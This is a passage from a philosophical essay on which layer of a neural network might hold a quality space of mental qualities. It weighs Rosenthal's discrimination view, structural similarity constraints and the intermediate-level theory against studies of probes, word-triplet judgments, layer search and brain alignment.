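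The same holds at every later layer, so the output scores are identical too. Sampling might still produce different answers, but the probabilities would be the same, so no number of trials could distinguish the inputs.

The activations have to match at every position. If they matched only at the last token of a prompt, attention in later layers could still bring in a difference from an earlier token. The network must also have no connection that bypasses the layer. The residual stream doesn't bypass it if we measure the stream itself, between blocks.

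In a language model that writes its answer token by token, the argument covers only the first token. To produce the next one, the model's lower layers can use the activations they stored for the prompt, where the two inputs may still differ. A model that writes a long answer could therefore recover a difference that had vanished at layer l on the first pass.

It follows that if a network distinguishes two inputs in a one-token answer, their activations must differ at every layer, so we can't use its discriminations to single out a layer. But activations can differ at every layer without the network distinguishing the inputs. In the toy network of apples and balls, the red apple and the green apple have different activations at all three layers but get the same output score. If we extend Rosenthal's view to that network, its quality space contains just two positions, one for apples and one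 for balls, and colour doesn't affect an input's position.

### Probes and the network's own responses

A probe is a small classifier trained on a layer's activations to recover some property of the input. Suppose a probe on an early layer can distinguish two reds, but the model outputs "same" whenever we show it both. Has the model discriminated between them?

On Rosenthal's view, a person who answers "same" may still have discriminated the stimuli, because people discriminate many things without being aware of it. In one experiment he cites, a second image followed each coloured stimulus so quickly that people reported not seeing the colour. When they had to guess it, they were right more than 80% of the time. The unseen stimuli also primed people, affecting their later responses. Rosenthal rejects the idea that such effects are merely neural and involve no mental qualities. He argues that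 if merely neural processes could explain unconscious discrimination, they could explain conscious discrimination too, and conscious qualities would do nothing.

But priming and forced choice both reveal a difference through the person's own responses, whereas a probe's output is not the model's response. In *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of earlier studies of contrast, arguing that using a trained classifier mixes up what the model perceives with how well the classifier performs.

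Making the model guess which of the two reds is redder would be a closer counterpart to forced choice. To test for priming, we could put one of the reds earlier in the prompt and measure whether it shifts the scores of later answers. If swapping one red for the other never affects any output, the probe is detecting a difference that the model itself doesn't use.

A decent argument for probes is that Rosenthal accepts an animal's trained responses as evidence of what it can discriminate, so a probe's responses should arguably count too. One answer is that the animal has to learn the response with its own pathways, while a probe on an early layer bypasses every later layer, including any that no longer distinguishes the two reds. Retraining only the map from the final layer to the answer would be more like training an animal. But what the network can discriminate would then depend on how much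 training we allow, which Rosenthal's definition doesn't specify.

Researchers who estimate just-noticeable differences (JNDs) from activations also have to assume that something in the network responds to changes in those activations. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) estimates a network's sensitivity to hue from how fast its activations change as the hue changes. A faster change should mean a smaller JND, but only under that assumption.

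Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, tested more than 50 image encoders, which turn pictures into lists of numbers for other systems to use. For each reference colour they sampled 500 nearby colours, half of them inside the region that people can't distinguish from the reference. They treated the 250 colours whose activations were closest to the reference's as the network's version of that region. The best encoder's overlap with the human region was about 0.22, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Picking 250 colours at random should score about 0.33, so the figure is hard to interpret. The researchers also fixed the size of the network's region in advance, so the result is little evidence of what any system using the encoder would discriminate.

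### A space built from a model's own answers

Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, built quality spaces from models' answers without choosing a layer. They asked each model to rate, from 1 to 9, the visual similarity of every pair among 360 photographs of rocks (64,620 pairs), then used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space. The method is closer to Clark's than to Rosenthal's because it starts from overall similarity. But the models were asked about the rocks, not their own states, so Rosenthal's worry about introspection doesn't apply directly.

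GPT-4o's ratings bunched at the low end of the scale. A second prompt, which encouraged middling ratings, spread them out, but the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92 and gave almost identical spaces. The scaling method Sanders and colleagues used depends only on the order of the ratings.

GPT-4o's eight-dimensional space, rotated to fit one built from human ratings, agreed closely with it on lightness (a correlation of 0.93) but poorly on red versus green (0.32). With ten dimensions, the red-green correlation rose to 0.80, so the information was there, but eight dimensions had not captured it well. Someone who builds a space this way avoids choosing a layer but still has to choose the number of dimensions.

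The spaces also predicted how people sorted 120 of the rocks into ten categories. GPT-4o's space accounted for about 89% of the variation in people's choices, compared with 84% for the space from human ratings. This gap doesn't show that GPT-4o's space captures human similarity better, because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy. The gap nearly vanished once the researchers added five more human-rated features. Spaces built from activations did worse, at 73% for the image encoder CLIP and 55% for the classifier ResNet-50. But these were different networks, and two of the four vision-language models scored only 74% and 76%, so GPT-4o's advantage may come as much from the model as from the method. A model's answers can also conflict with the distances in its own layers.

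### When the answer depends on the question

One objection is that a network may have no single set of discriminations. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues asked models whether a faint pattern was visible, using 25 wordings and the same kinds of image, and some models' answers depended heavily on the wording. Chen and colleagues found that naming the type of distortion in the question made four models more sensitive, lowering the first JND for blur by 38% on average.

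Rosenthal expects some variation of this kind in people and holds that a person's repertoire of qualities varies slightly with it. We could treat a prompt as one of the circumstances and say that the model has a slightly different space for each prompt. That is consistent, but the model would then have a great many spaces if small changes in wording have large effects.

I think a better reply comes from Rosenthal's claim that any indication of a difference counts, whether or not the person reports it. By that rule, we should credit the network with the finest discriminations it makes on any fair test. If a model detects a slight blur only when we mention blur, it could tell the blurred picture from the sharp one all along. Researchers would have to confirm the best result on new pictures, because the lowest of 25 noisy threshold estimates will usually be too low.

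Taking the finest discrimination doesn't help when two questions get conflicting answers. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, showed Claude models new drawings of 25 illusions, such as two equal lines whose arrowheads make one look longer to people. When asked which line is actually longer, or the equivalent for other illusions, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time. When the question was how the picture looks, the illusory answers returned, even if the prompt stated the truth. With the truth stated and reasoning allowed, 85% of the answers that picked a side were illusory.

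Rosenthal distinguishes discriminating stimuli from reporting how they appear. Since the quality space comes from discriminations among stimuli, the factual question is the relevant one. The answers about how the figures look are at most evidence of how things appear to the model, and may not be even that. Watanabe notes that the models may have learnt how people describe such pictures. For several of the figures, the models gave the illusory answer just as often when the drawing lacked the features that produce the illusion.

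### Which internal states have the qualities

Even with a complete and stable set of discriminations, we could not identify which of a network's internal states have the qualities. Rosenthal defines mental qualities as the properties of perceptual states that make discrimination possible, so some states must have them. Every layer of a network is a candidate for containing those states, because every layer carries the differences that the network's answers depend on.

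A defender can reply that the structure of the space and its location are separate questions. We can know that orange lies between red and yellow in someone's quality space without knowing which neurons are responsible. The reply seems right, but some will reject its consequence that two networks that gave the same answers on every test would have the same quality space, however different their layers were.

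Rosenthal can accept that consequence for mental qualities. Leaving the location open is harder for consciousness, because on Rosenthal's separate theory a quality is conscious only when its owner is aware of being in a state that has it. Applying that theory to a network would require identifying the state. One could look for the layer whose distances best fit the network's own JND counts, but Rosenthal would treat a good fit only as evidence of where the qualities are, since the network's discriminations would still determine what those qualities are.

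## The view that the right layer best matches similarity judgments

Some structuralists about experience rely on fit with similarity judgments more heavily than Rosenthal does. They use the match between brain activity and those judgments to decide which parts of the brain to consider at all. Their method is easy to apply to networks, where the layer whose dissimilarity matrix best matches the judgments becomes the leading candidate for the quality space.

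### The structural similarity constraint

In *A structural constraint on neural correlates of consciousness*, Fink, Kob and Lyre (2021) begin with the problem of separating the brain activity that underlies an experience from activity that is merely statistically correlated with it. Some correlated activity only comes before or after the experience, or has a common cause with it.

Their proposal has two assumptions. The first is that scientists can identify an experience only by its place among other experiences. The second is that the brain mirrors this arrangement. Mirroring has a fairly exact meaning here. Let R(a, b, c) mean that brain pattern a is at least as close to pattern b as to pattern c, and let S be the corresponding relation of similarity between experiences. A mapping h from patterns to experiences preserves structure if, for all patterns,

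R(a, b, c) ⇒ S(h(a), h(b), h(c))

Several patterns may map to the same experience, because a person can lose neurons without their colour experience changing. But every experience needs at least one pattern. The brain can therefore have plenty of structure that never shows up in experience, but experience can't have structure that the brain lacks.

Fink and colleagues call this the structural similarity constraint, and they use it mainly to rule out candidate neural bases. If a brain area orders colours differently from the way people experience them, it is not the basis of colour experience, however reliably it responds to colour. On their view, nobody can find the neural basis of one shade of red alone, only of a whole system that has a state for each colour. Someone testing layers would likewise need stimuli from across the whole domain.

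### Colour in V1 and V4

Their model case is an experiment in Brouwer and Heeger's *Decoding and Reconstructing Color from Responses in Human Visual Cortex* (2009). People looked at eight colours while a scanner recorded activity across their visual cortex. The colours were equally light and evenly spaced around a ring in a standard colour space, where equal distances are meant to look like equal differences.

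Brouwer and Heeger's classifier could tell which colour a person was seeing from activity in several areas, including V1, V4 and a neighbouring area called VO1. They then plotted each area's patterns along the two directions in which they varied most. In V4 and VO1, the colours followed their perceptual order, with similar colours producing the most similar activity. Brouwer and Heeger did not find this order in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, even though the classifier did best there.

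Fink and colleagues conclude that V1 probably processes colour at a stage before colour experience, and that V4 is the best current candidate for its basis. They add that V4 did better than V1, V2 and V3 in a later study by Brouwer and Heeger that used a different colour space. But VO1 also passed the original test, so the constraint alone leaves at least two candidates. Fink and colleagues accept this, since they expect that more than one area may be sufficient for the same experience, provided each has the right structure.

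A match is stronger evidence when it is less likely to happen by chance. Eight colours can be arranged round a ring in 2,520 orders, ignoring starting point and direction, so an area that arranged them at random would almost certainly not match. Three colours have only one order, so every area would match. Fink and colleagues make the same point about very simple domains such as hunger and satiety, where they expect that the constraint may never distinguish between candidates.

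### Neighbouring stages inherit structure

Paßler and Doerig object that the stages just before and after the right one can share its structure. Neuroscientists already knew of this problem with ordinary correlations, since whatever feeds into the basis of an experience, or receives its output, tends to correlate with the experience too. If V4 is the basis of colour experience, an area that only receives signals from V4 could show the same ring of colours, and with a noisy scanner its ring might even look cleaner than V4's.

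They respond by keeping the degree of match as a "soft criterion", which can make one candidate more likely than another but can't settle the matter. They also want to require that later processing uses the structure. Fink and colleagues hold a similar view. They describe their constraint as comparative, since V4 matches colour space imperfectly but better than its rivals, and they expect researchers to combine it with other constraints.

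I think inheritance is a bigger problem in transformers than in brains, because each block only adds a correction to the residual stream. Let x_i and x_j be the stream vectors for two stimuli, and let f_i and f_j be what the next block adds to them. By the triangle inequality,

| ‖(x_i + f_i) − (x_j + f_j)‖ − ‖x_i − x_j‖ | ≤ ‖f_i − f_j‖

If two pictures are 10 units apart at one layer and the block's additions for them differ by 0.5, they must be between 9.5 and 10.5 units apart at the next layer. Llama 3.1 70B has a long run of layers that add little to the residual stream, so these layers will probably match any set of judgments about equally well. Which of them matches best will then mean little, and a researcher would do better to report the whole run.

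Fink and colleagues worry that brain scans are too coarse to show structure at the level of single neurons, and that some apparent matches are artefacts of measurement. Networks avoid this difficulty when their weights are available, because researchers can then read every activation exactly.

### Whose judgments should the layer match?

So far the target has been human judgment, which makes sense when the brain being scanned is human. For a network, the target could be either people's judgments or the network's own.

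Fink and colleagues' reasoning about people favours using the network's own similarity judgments. They hold that researchers must first map the quality space of the individual whose brain they are studying, because individuals differ and each experience depends on the whole space. On their view, people with red–green colour blindness differ from other people in all their colour experiences, not only those of red and green, because their space as a whole has a different shape. (Brouwer and Heeger's experiment doesn't meet this requirement, since its target was a standard colour space.) If two people can differ this much, a network can presumably differ from people even more.

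Using human judgments as the target assumes that the network's quality space is human-like, but a researcher might hope to find out whether it is. Even if the space were very unlike ours, some layer would match human judgments better than the others did, and this method would select it.

The choice can change the winner even in the toy network of apples and balls. Suppose people sort its four pictures mainly by colour: they find two red things most alike, then two things of the same kind, and find pictures that differ in both respects least alike. The toy network can't answer questions about similarity, but the difference between its output scores for two pictures can stand in for an answer. Rank correlations with the two targets are then:

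| Target | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who sort mainly by colour | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| The network's own output scores | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 |

The human target picks out the first layer and the network's own outputs pick out the third.

The case for human judgments is mostly practical. Many networks can't answer a similarity question, and those that can may answer badly for reasons unrelated to any quality space. Paßler and Doerig accept something similar about people. They treat reports as a good guide to experience only under normal conditions, and point out that a locked-in patient who can't report anything may still have richly structured experience. (A model trained to output similarity ratings avoids the difficulty, but its last layers will fit its answers more or less by design.)

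The type of judgment matters too. Fink and colleagues admit that different psychophysical methods give somewhat different spaces, so the constraint picks out an area only relative to a method. With Victor and Conte's textures, for example, one layer of a network could best fit people's discriminations while another best fits their similarity judgments.

### Word triplets in 32 language models

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, compared human judgments with both model layers and model answers. They used words as stimuli and studied meaning, so their work tests the method rather than looking for mental qualities.

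The human data came from an existing collection of word triplets. For each triplet, at least 17 people chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Linhardt and colleagues used the 2,539 triplets on which the vote was not tied. They gave each word separately to 32 small and medium-sized language models from six families. At each layer, they subtracted the average activation and found which of the two words had an activation at a smaller angle to the third word's. A layer's score is the share of triplets where this word matches the human majority's choice. Each triplet tests one instance of the relation R(a, b, c), so the score measures fairly directly how close a layer comes to satisfying the structural constraint.

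Random guessing would score 50%. The average person agreed with the majority 82% of the time, and the best layer of most models came close to that. The smallest model, OpenELM with 270 million parameters, reached 79%. Model size made no consistent difference to the best layer's score.

The best layer depended on the model family. In OpenELM-1.1B the score rose almost steadily until the last third of the network. In Gemma2-2B it had two separate peaks, though training the model to follow instructions flattened them considerably. Scores generally kept rising until fairly late in the network. They varied most smoothly along the residual stream, as expected, since each layer inherits the stream from the one before it, and most erratically in the attention outputs. When something other than the residual stream had the top score, it was usually a single attention layer, and an isolated peak like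 that is somewhat suspect.

Instruction training also raised the best layer's score substantially in some model families, for instance from 0.66 to 0.79 in Qwen-2.5-7B. Linhardt and colleagues interpret this as a change in the models' internal spaces. That may be right, but the instruction-trained models received each word inside a chat template, while the others received it with almost no surrounding text, so part of the gain could come from the template.

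Linhardt and colleagues also put the question in words to the 15 instruction-trained models. Both score columns below measure agreement with the human majority, and an invalid answer is anything other than one of the two words on offer:

| Model (B = billion parameters) | Best layer | Own answers | Invalid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.80 | 0.48 | 1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0% |
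| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 4% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.79 | 0.79 | 2% |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 1% |
| Gemma2-9B | 0.82 | 0.83 | 3% |
| OpenELM-1.1B | 0.80 | 0.00 | 100% |

The gap between layers and answers is huge in the smallest models and vanishes in the largest.

Linhardt and colleagues compared each model's layers and its answers with human judgments, but did not report how often the layers and the answers agreed with each other. The scores do put limits on that agreement. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best layer agreed with people on 80% of triplets and the answers on 48%, so the layer and the answers must have disagreed on at least 32%. In Gemma2-9B the two scores are almost equal, but the layer differed from the human choice on 18% of triplets and the answers on 17%. If those were different triplets, the layer and the answers disagreed on 35% of the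 total. Equal scores can therefore come from quite different similarity structures. Finding the layer that best matches the model's own judgments would require comparing the choices triplet by triplet.

Small models may show a gap because they are bad at following instructions, rather than because their real similarity structure differs from the one in their best layer. OpenELM plainly had this problem. It almost never gave an answer in the required form, so its score of zero is not evidence about its similarity structure.

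Llama-3.2-1B's score is harder to explain, because 99% of its answers were valid. A model can produce one of the two permitted words without making the comparison, for example by always choosing the first. People preferred the first word in 70% of the triplets as originally ordered, so always choosing it would score 0.7 in that order and 0.3 in reverse. Linhardt and colleagues randomised the order, which would bring the score to 0.5. They found large effects of order only in the smaller Qwen models, so Llama's problem is probably something else. Still, its score of 0.48 looks more like guessing than like a different but coherent similarity structure for word meanings. A model with such a structure should give consistent answers when the question changes in irrelevant ways, which a researcher could test.

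Linhardt and colleagues suggest that small models may contain more knowledge than their answers show, and that the best layer's score may be an approximate upper limit on the score of the answers. A result in their appendix counts against the second suggestion. They tested two small models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. No layer of either scored above 0.71, but the larger one's answers scored 0.80. A model that reasons for hundreds of words can reach a judgment that isn't present in its activations for the single words, so its answers may score higher than any layer measured this way.

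Some disagreements between people and layers look systematic. Most people chose *meow* over *rat* as closer in meaning to *cat*, but *rat* was closer in the best layers of all the models without instruction training. For *dryer*, people chose *lint*, while *dishwasher* was closer in those layers. People sometimes seem to go by association, while the layers group things of the same type. Linhardt and colleagues chose these examples for their clear disagreement, so they can't show how common the pattern is. But the question "which is closer in meaning?" leaves open which kind of closeness counts, so *rat* may be a reasonable answer even though it is scored as an error.

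### Why the best of many layers scores too high

A researcher who tests every layer and reports the best score will overestimate how well that layer matches human similarity judgments. Even if no layer were related to those judgments, some would match them slightly better than others by chance, and the researcher would report the highest of these chance scores. The more layers a network has, the larger this effect can be.

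Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, put a limit on it. Suppose a researcher makes M comparisons between things that are in fact unrelated. Each score S has a chance level μ and a typical spread σ, in the sense that for every t ≥ 0

P(S − μ ≥ t) ≤ exp(−t²/2σ²)

The probability that at least one score exceeds μ + t is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, which is M times the right-hand side. From this it follows that

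E[max] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M)

where E[max] is the average value of the best score and C is a constant. Setting C to 3 is always enough when there are at least two comparisons. Nothing here requires the scores to be independent.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, C can be as low as √2, which gives the tighter limit μ + σ√(2 ln M). With σ = 0.05, the best score from a 32-layer network will on average be at most 0.13 above chance. Comparing every layer of a 32-layer network with every layer of a 40-layer one gives 1,280 comparisons, which raises the limit to 0.19. If the scores were independent, the best would average about 0.10 and 0.17 above chance, fairly close to these limits. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is usually smaller.

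The random variation in each layer's score matters more than the number of layers. With 2,539 triplets, the score of a layer performing at chance would have a standard deviation of about 0.01, if we treat the triplets as independent. Even with 100 layers to choose from, luck would raise the best score from 0.50 to 0.53 at most. So luck can't explain why Linhardt and colleagues' best layers score around 0.8, but it could well explain why one layer scores 0.80 and another 0.79. Luck would be a much bigger problem in a study with a few dozen stimuli.

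Gröger and colleagues correct for the search by shuffling. Their procedure, adapted to a network and a set of human judgments, would go like this:

1. Find the best match between the human judgments and any layer.
2. Shuffle the stimulus labels on the human side, so that the judgment about red and orange might now go with the activations for green and blue.
3. Find the best match again, using the same shuffle for every layer.
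4. Repeat many times, and see how often a shuffled best score equals or beats the real one.

Using one shuffle for all layers keeps the resemblances between layers intact, so the correction is no harsher than it needs to be. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the threshold τ is the 191st smallest of the 201 best scores, counting the real one. If the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

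max((T − τ)/(1 − τ), 0)

where T is the real best score. If T is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, for instance, the corrected score is 0.125. Correcting each layer separately and then taking the maximum doesn't work. When Gröger and colleagues tried it on random data, scores still rose with the number of layers.

The correction shows whether any layer matches better than chance, but not whether the top layer matches better than the runner-up, which is what someone looking for the quality space wants to know. A simple check is to choose the best-matching layer using half of the stimuli, score it on the other half, and repeat with different splits. If the chosen layer keeps changing, the data don't single out a layer.

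### Neighbours, distances and the structure that networks share

Gröger and colleagues developed their correction to test the "Platonic representation hypothesis", according to which neural networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they improve, even when some process only images and others only text. They compared 204 pairs of image and language models on 1,024 captioned pictures. Before correction, pairs with more capable language models scored higher on both CKA and neighbour overlap. After correction, the correlation between language ability and CKA fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which items are neighbours, but not in their overall geometry.

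Part of the reason is that CKA tends to give wide layers a high score by chance when there are few stimuli. This can distort a ranking of an image network's layers, which often differ in width. The chance level of neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours and n stimuli, regardless of layer width.

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this conclusion confuses the contrast between local and global structure with the contrast between which items are related and how far apart they are. They added a global measure that ignores distances. For each layer, they found the set of links that joins all the items with the least total length, then counted how many links two layers shared. After the same correction for searching over layers, all 204 pairs agreed better than chance on both this measure and neighbours, and agreement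 on both generally rose with model size.

You et al. then gave less credit for a shared link the more its length differed between the two networks. Under a lenient rule, agreement stayed at 86% of its original level for neighbours and 83% for the global links. Under a rule a hundred times stricter, it fell to about 6% for both. Some fall was inevitable because the rule can only reduce credit. More tellingly, the tendency for agreement to be higher among larger models also weakened. On this evidence, networks share a good deal of structure at both scales, but much less of it concerns exact distances.

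Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) compared every pair of layers, instead of only the best pair, in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* On the same kind of picture and caption data, an image model and a language model shared at most 14% of neighbours, mainly in later layers, compared with about 1% by chance and up to 54% for two image models. With cleaner and more detailed captions, the overlap between image and language models rose above 30%.

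These three studies compare networks with each other, not with human similarity judgments. They matter for the best-match view because a layer can match a target well in one respect and badly in another. Linhardt and colleagues found a similar pattern when comparing layers with people. Their best layers usually picked the same word as the majority, but how strongly a layer preferred one word correlated only weakly (below 0.4) with how strongly people agreed. Fink and colleagues leave open whether the structure of experience includes distances. If only the order of similarities counts, many layers already come close to human judgments of meaning. If distances count too, a high score on triplets is much weaker evidence that a layer is the right one.

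## The view that the right layer lies in the middle

A search for the best match tests every layer without favouring any in advance, but some theorists of perception offer a reason to look in the middle first. The linguist Ray Jackendoff and the philosopher Jesse Prinz hold that conscious perception happens at an intermediate stage, after the brain has registered local details and before it has recognised what things are. Machine-learning researchers have also found that a network's middle layers are often the most useful for tasks outside its training. Jackendoff and Prinz wrote about people, and the machine-learning finding is about usefulness, so placing a network's quality space in its middle layers goes beyond both claims.

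### The intermediate level of perception

Jackendoff, in *Consciousness and the Computational Mind* (1987), called this view the Intermediate Level Theory. Prinz's *Does Consciousness Outstrip Sensation?* (National Humanities Center, 2010) explains how it applies to vision. Low-level vision, in brain area V1, registers small edges and bits of colour. Intermediate-level vision, in areas V2 to V7, joins these into whole shapes, separates them from the background and represents them as they look from the viewer's position. High-level responses don't depend on the viewpoint. A rose produces the same one from different angles and in different light, which helps us recognise it.

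Prinz argues that only the intermediate level has the same contents as experience. We see whole objects from a particular viewpoint. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* (Kemmerer, 2015) quotes Prinz asking what it could be like to see "chairness" rather than a particular chair. Jackendoff similarly argues that anyone who tries to picture forks in general ends up picturing one fork.

Some experiments count against the low level. When two colours alternate fast enough, people see a single blended colour, but V1 still responds to the two colours separately. The blending happens at the intermediate level. Prinz argues against the high level by pointing out that many of its neurons respond in much the same way whatever an object's size, position or orientation, even though people can see all three.

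Prinz makes the same claim for hearing. When we listen to a sentence, we hear connected words and phrases, but we also hear the speaker's accent, pitch and volume. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of one of Jackendoff's later books, he holds that our experience of language mostly mirrors the sound structure of speech, and that we don't experience its meaning.

These examples suggest two tests for a quality space. Two views of the same rose look different, so they should have different positions, and a purely viewpoint-free level would fail this test. A fast flicker between two colours looks the same as a steady blend of them, so those two stimuli should share a position, which they would not do in V1.

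The tests narrow the search but do not settle which layer is right. Prinz's intermediate range includes V4, the area that Fink and colleagues favour for colour, but it also includes V2 and V3, which matched the order of colours less well.

### Objections to the theory as applied to people

Many philosophers think that we experience concepts as well as sensations. Tim Bayne gives the example of associative agnosia, a disorder in which people can describe and even draw an object but can't say what it is. Bayne thinks their visual experience lacks something that other people's has. Prinz replies that knowing what an object is changes sensory experience in other ways, by affecting how we separate figure from background and by bringing images, words and emotions to mind.

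If Bayne is right, the intermediate level leaves out part of experience. It could still contain the quality space for colours and shapes, since both sides agree that people experience those. The objection is more serious for a network that processes only text, because the relevant similarities there are mostly similarities of meaning.

Prinz's full claim in *The Conscious Brain* is that perception becomes conscious when attention makes an intermediate representation available to working memory. Mole (2013), in a review of the book, asks how much the theory depends on the representation being intermediate. On a modest reading, attention explains consciousness, and in people it just happens to make only intermediate representations available to working memory. On an ambitious reading, no other kind of representation could be conscious.

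Mole argues against the ambitious reading by citing a man with schizophrenia who described what he saw as flat and made up of hundreds of pieces. It sounds like the man was conscious of something below the intermediate level. Prinz also writes that we might be conscious of more abstract representations if consciousness existed for theoretical reasoning rather than for deciding what to do.

If the modest reading is right, the facts about people give little reason to expect a network's quality space to be in the middle layers. To locate that space, one would first have to find whatever in the network corresponds to attention and working memory, and then see which layers supply it with information.

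The theory is also less secure outside vision. Mole notes that, for taste, Prinz relies on where the relevant brain region sits in the order of processing, because scientists know little about what each stage represents. Someone who picks a network's middle layers just because they are in the middle similarly relies on their place in the order, not on what they represent.

### Middle layers and outside tasks

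The main machine-learning evidence comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which tested the activations at each layer of several language models on 32 text-embedding tasks. In these tasks, each text becomes a single list of numbers, and a simple procedure uses only those lists to classify the texts, group them or rank them by relevance.

In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle. The pattern held for transformers that predict the next word, such as Pythia and Llama 3. It also held for BERT, which fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and for Mamba, which isn't a transformer. The comparison slightly favours intermediate layers because there are many of them and only one final layer, but that is unlikely to explain the larger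 gaps.

Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers have discarded superficial noise without yet specialising in the network's own output. This fits other researchers' finding that late layers turn towards the next word. If so, the middle layers' advantage should shrink when a network's output is itself meant for general use, and there is some evidence that it does. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026) tested models trained specifically to produce useful lists of numbers. One of them, jina-embeddings-v4, did best at its final layer, by more than 2.5 points. Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B did best at layer 20 of 28, but only by 80.16 to 80.10.

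### What the compression measure shows

Skean and colleagues also measured how spread out the activations are at each layer. Let Z be a table with one row for each token in a text, holding that token's activation. Let K = ZZᵀ, the table of dot products between every pair of tokens. Each eigenvalue λ_i of K is the total squared length of the activations along one of their main directions. Dividing by the sum of the eigenvalues, tr K, gives each direction's share. The matrix-based entropy of order α is then

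S_α(Z) = (1/(1 − α)) · log Σ_i (λ_i / tr K)^α

Skean and colleagues mostly use the limit as α approaches 1, which is the familiar entropy formula

S(Z) = −Σ_i p_i log p_i, where p_i = λ_i / tr K

If one direction has almost all the length, the entropy is close to 0. If r directions have equal shares, it is log r.

In Pythia, entropy fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The dip deepened during training and was greater in larger versions of the model. In BERT, entropy stayed fairly high throughout. Skean and colleagues think that training a network to predict the next word leads it to compress its input partway through, and that BERT compresses less because it processes the whole text at once. But BERT's intermediate layers also outperformed its final layer on the text tasks, so intermediate layers can have this advantage without strong compression.

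Entropy also doesn't measure which stimuli are similar. In the toy network of apples and balls, the three layers have entropies of 0.26, 0.56 and 0.26, using natural logarithms and taking the four pictures as the rows of Z. The first and third layers have the same entropy, but no picture has the same nearest neighbour in both.

Later work makes the dip look even less relevant to a quality space. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, two of whom had also worked on *Layer by Layer*, traced it to a single token, the marker that opens every text. In the models they studied, this token's activation becomes enormous after the first few layers. If its squared length is M and the squared lengths of all the other tokens add up to R, the largest direction's share is at least

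M / (M + R)

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, and the first is 1,000 units long while the others are 1 unit long. The largest share is then at least 1,000,000/1,000,099, or 99.99%, and the entropy is below 0.002 however the other 99 tokens are arranged.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by removing the feed-forward network's contribution to the opening token at the first layer. Entropy then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. Because the opening token's huge activation is much the same whatever text follows, a dip that depends on it is poor evidence about how the network arranges different texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) adds that these huge activations appear abruptly within one layer, so the dip can mark a sharp boundary even if the similarities between texts don't change there.

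### Middle layers and the brain

Other evidence comes from comparing language models with brain recordings of people listening to speech. In *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026) used brain scans of three people who each listened to about 20 hours of podcasts, and recordings from electrodes in nine patients who heard one 30-minute podcast.

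Researchers took six language models from the OPT and Pythia families and, for each layer, fitted a linear formula that predicts brain activity from the layer's activations. They scored each layer by the correlation between predicted and actual activity on data not used for fitting. The highest-scoring layer was always between 40% and 70% of the way through the model, whereas the last layer was always the best at predicting the next word.

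They also estimated each layer's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its activations vary across many texts. Layers with a higher intrinsic dimension predicted the brain scans better, with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the language models. The layer with the highest dimension was usually the best predictor or next to it. But high dimension alone isn't enough for good prediction. When the researchers gave each word random features, raising the dimension helped very little, and the correlation with brain activity levelled off at about 0.04, compared with above 0.1 for the best model layers.

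The middle layers can be both compressed and high-dimensional because the two findings concern different sets of tokens. Both lines of research include the Pythia models, but the entropy describes the tokens within one text, where the opening token dominates, while Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello compared the last tokens of 10,000 different texts. The second measure is more relevant to a quality space because it concerns how the network distinguishes one stimulus from another.

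Other brain studies also tend to favour the middle layers, but they differ on which layer matches the brain best. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 brain-scanning studies and found a trend in favour of intermediate layers. Within that trend, LLaMA models peaked fairly early and OPT models about three-quarters of the way through, though a few other models did best in late layers. The best layer can also depend on the brain region. In *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (2026), the match with the primary auditory cortex during listening tended to rise again near the output.

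Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, found much less difference between layers. They used brain scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Most pairs of layers in a multilingual version of BERT did not differ significantly in how well they predicted activity in most of the 416 brain regions. Word vectors that ignore context did at least as well as the model's last layer. Intrinsic dimension peaked at layer 10 of 12 and did not track how well each layer predicted brain activity.

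The study has more listeners and languages than the one by Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello, but far less data per person, about an hour and a half instead of 20 hours. Its correlations were also very low, averaging at most 0.038 in any of the large brain networks, so it could easily have missed real differences between layers. The result is still a good reason not to assume that the peak is always in the middle layers.

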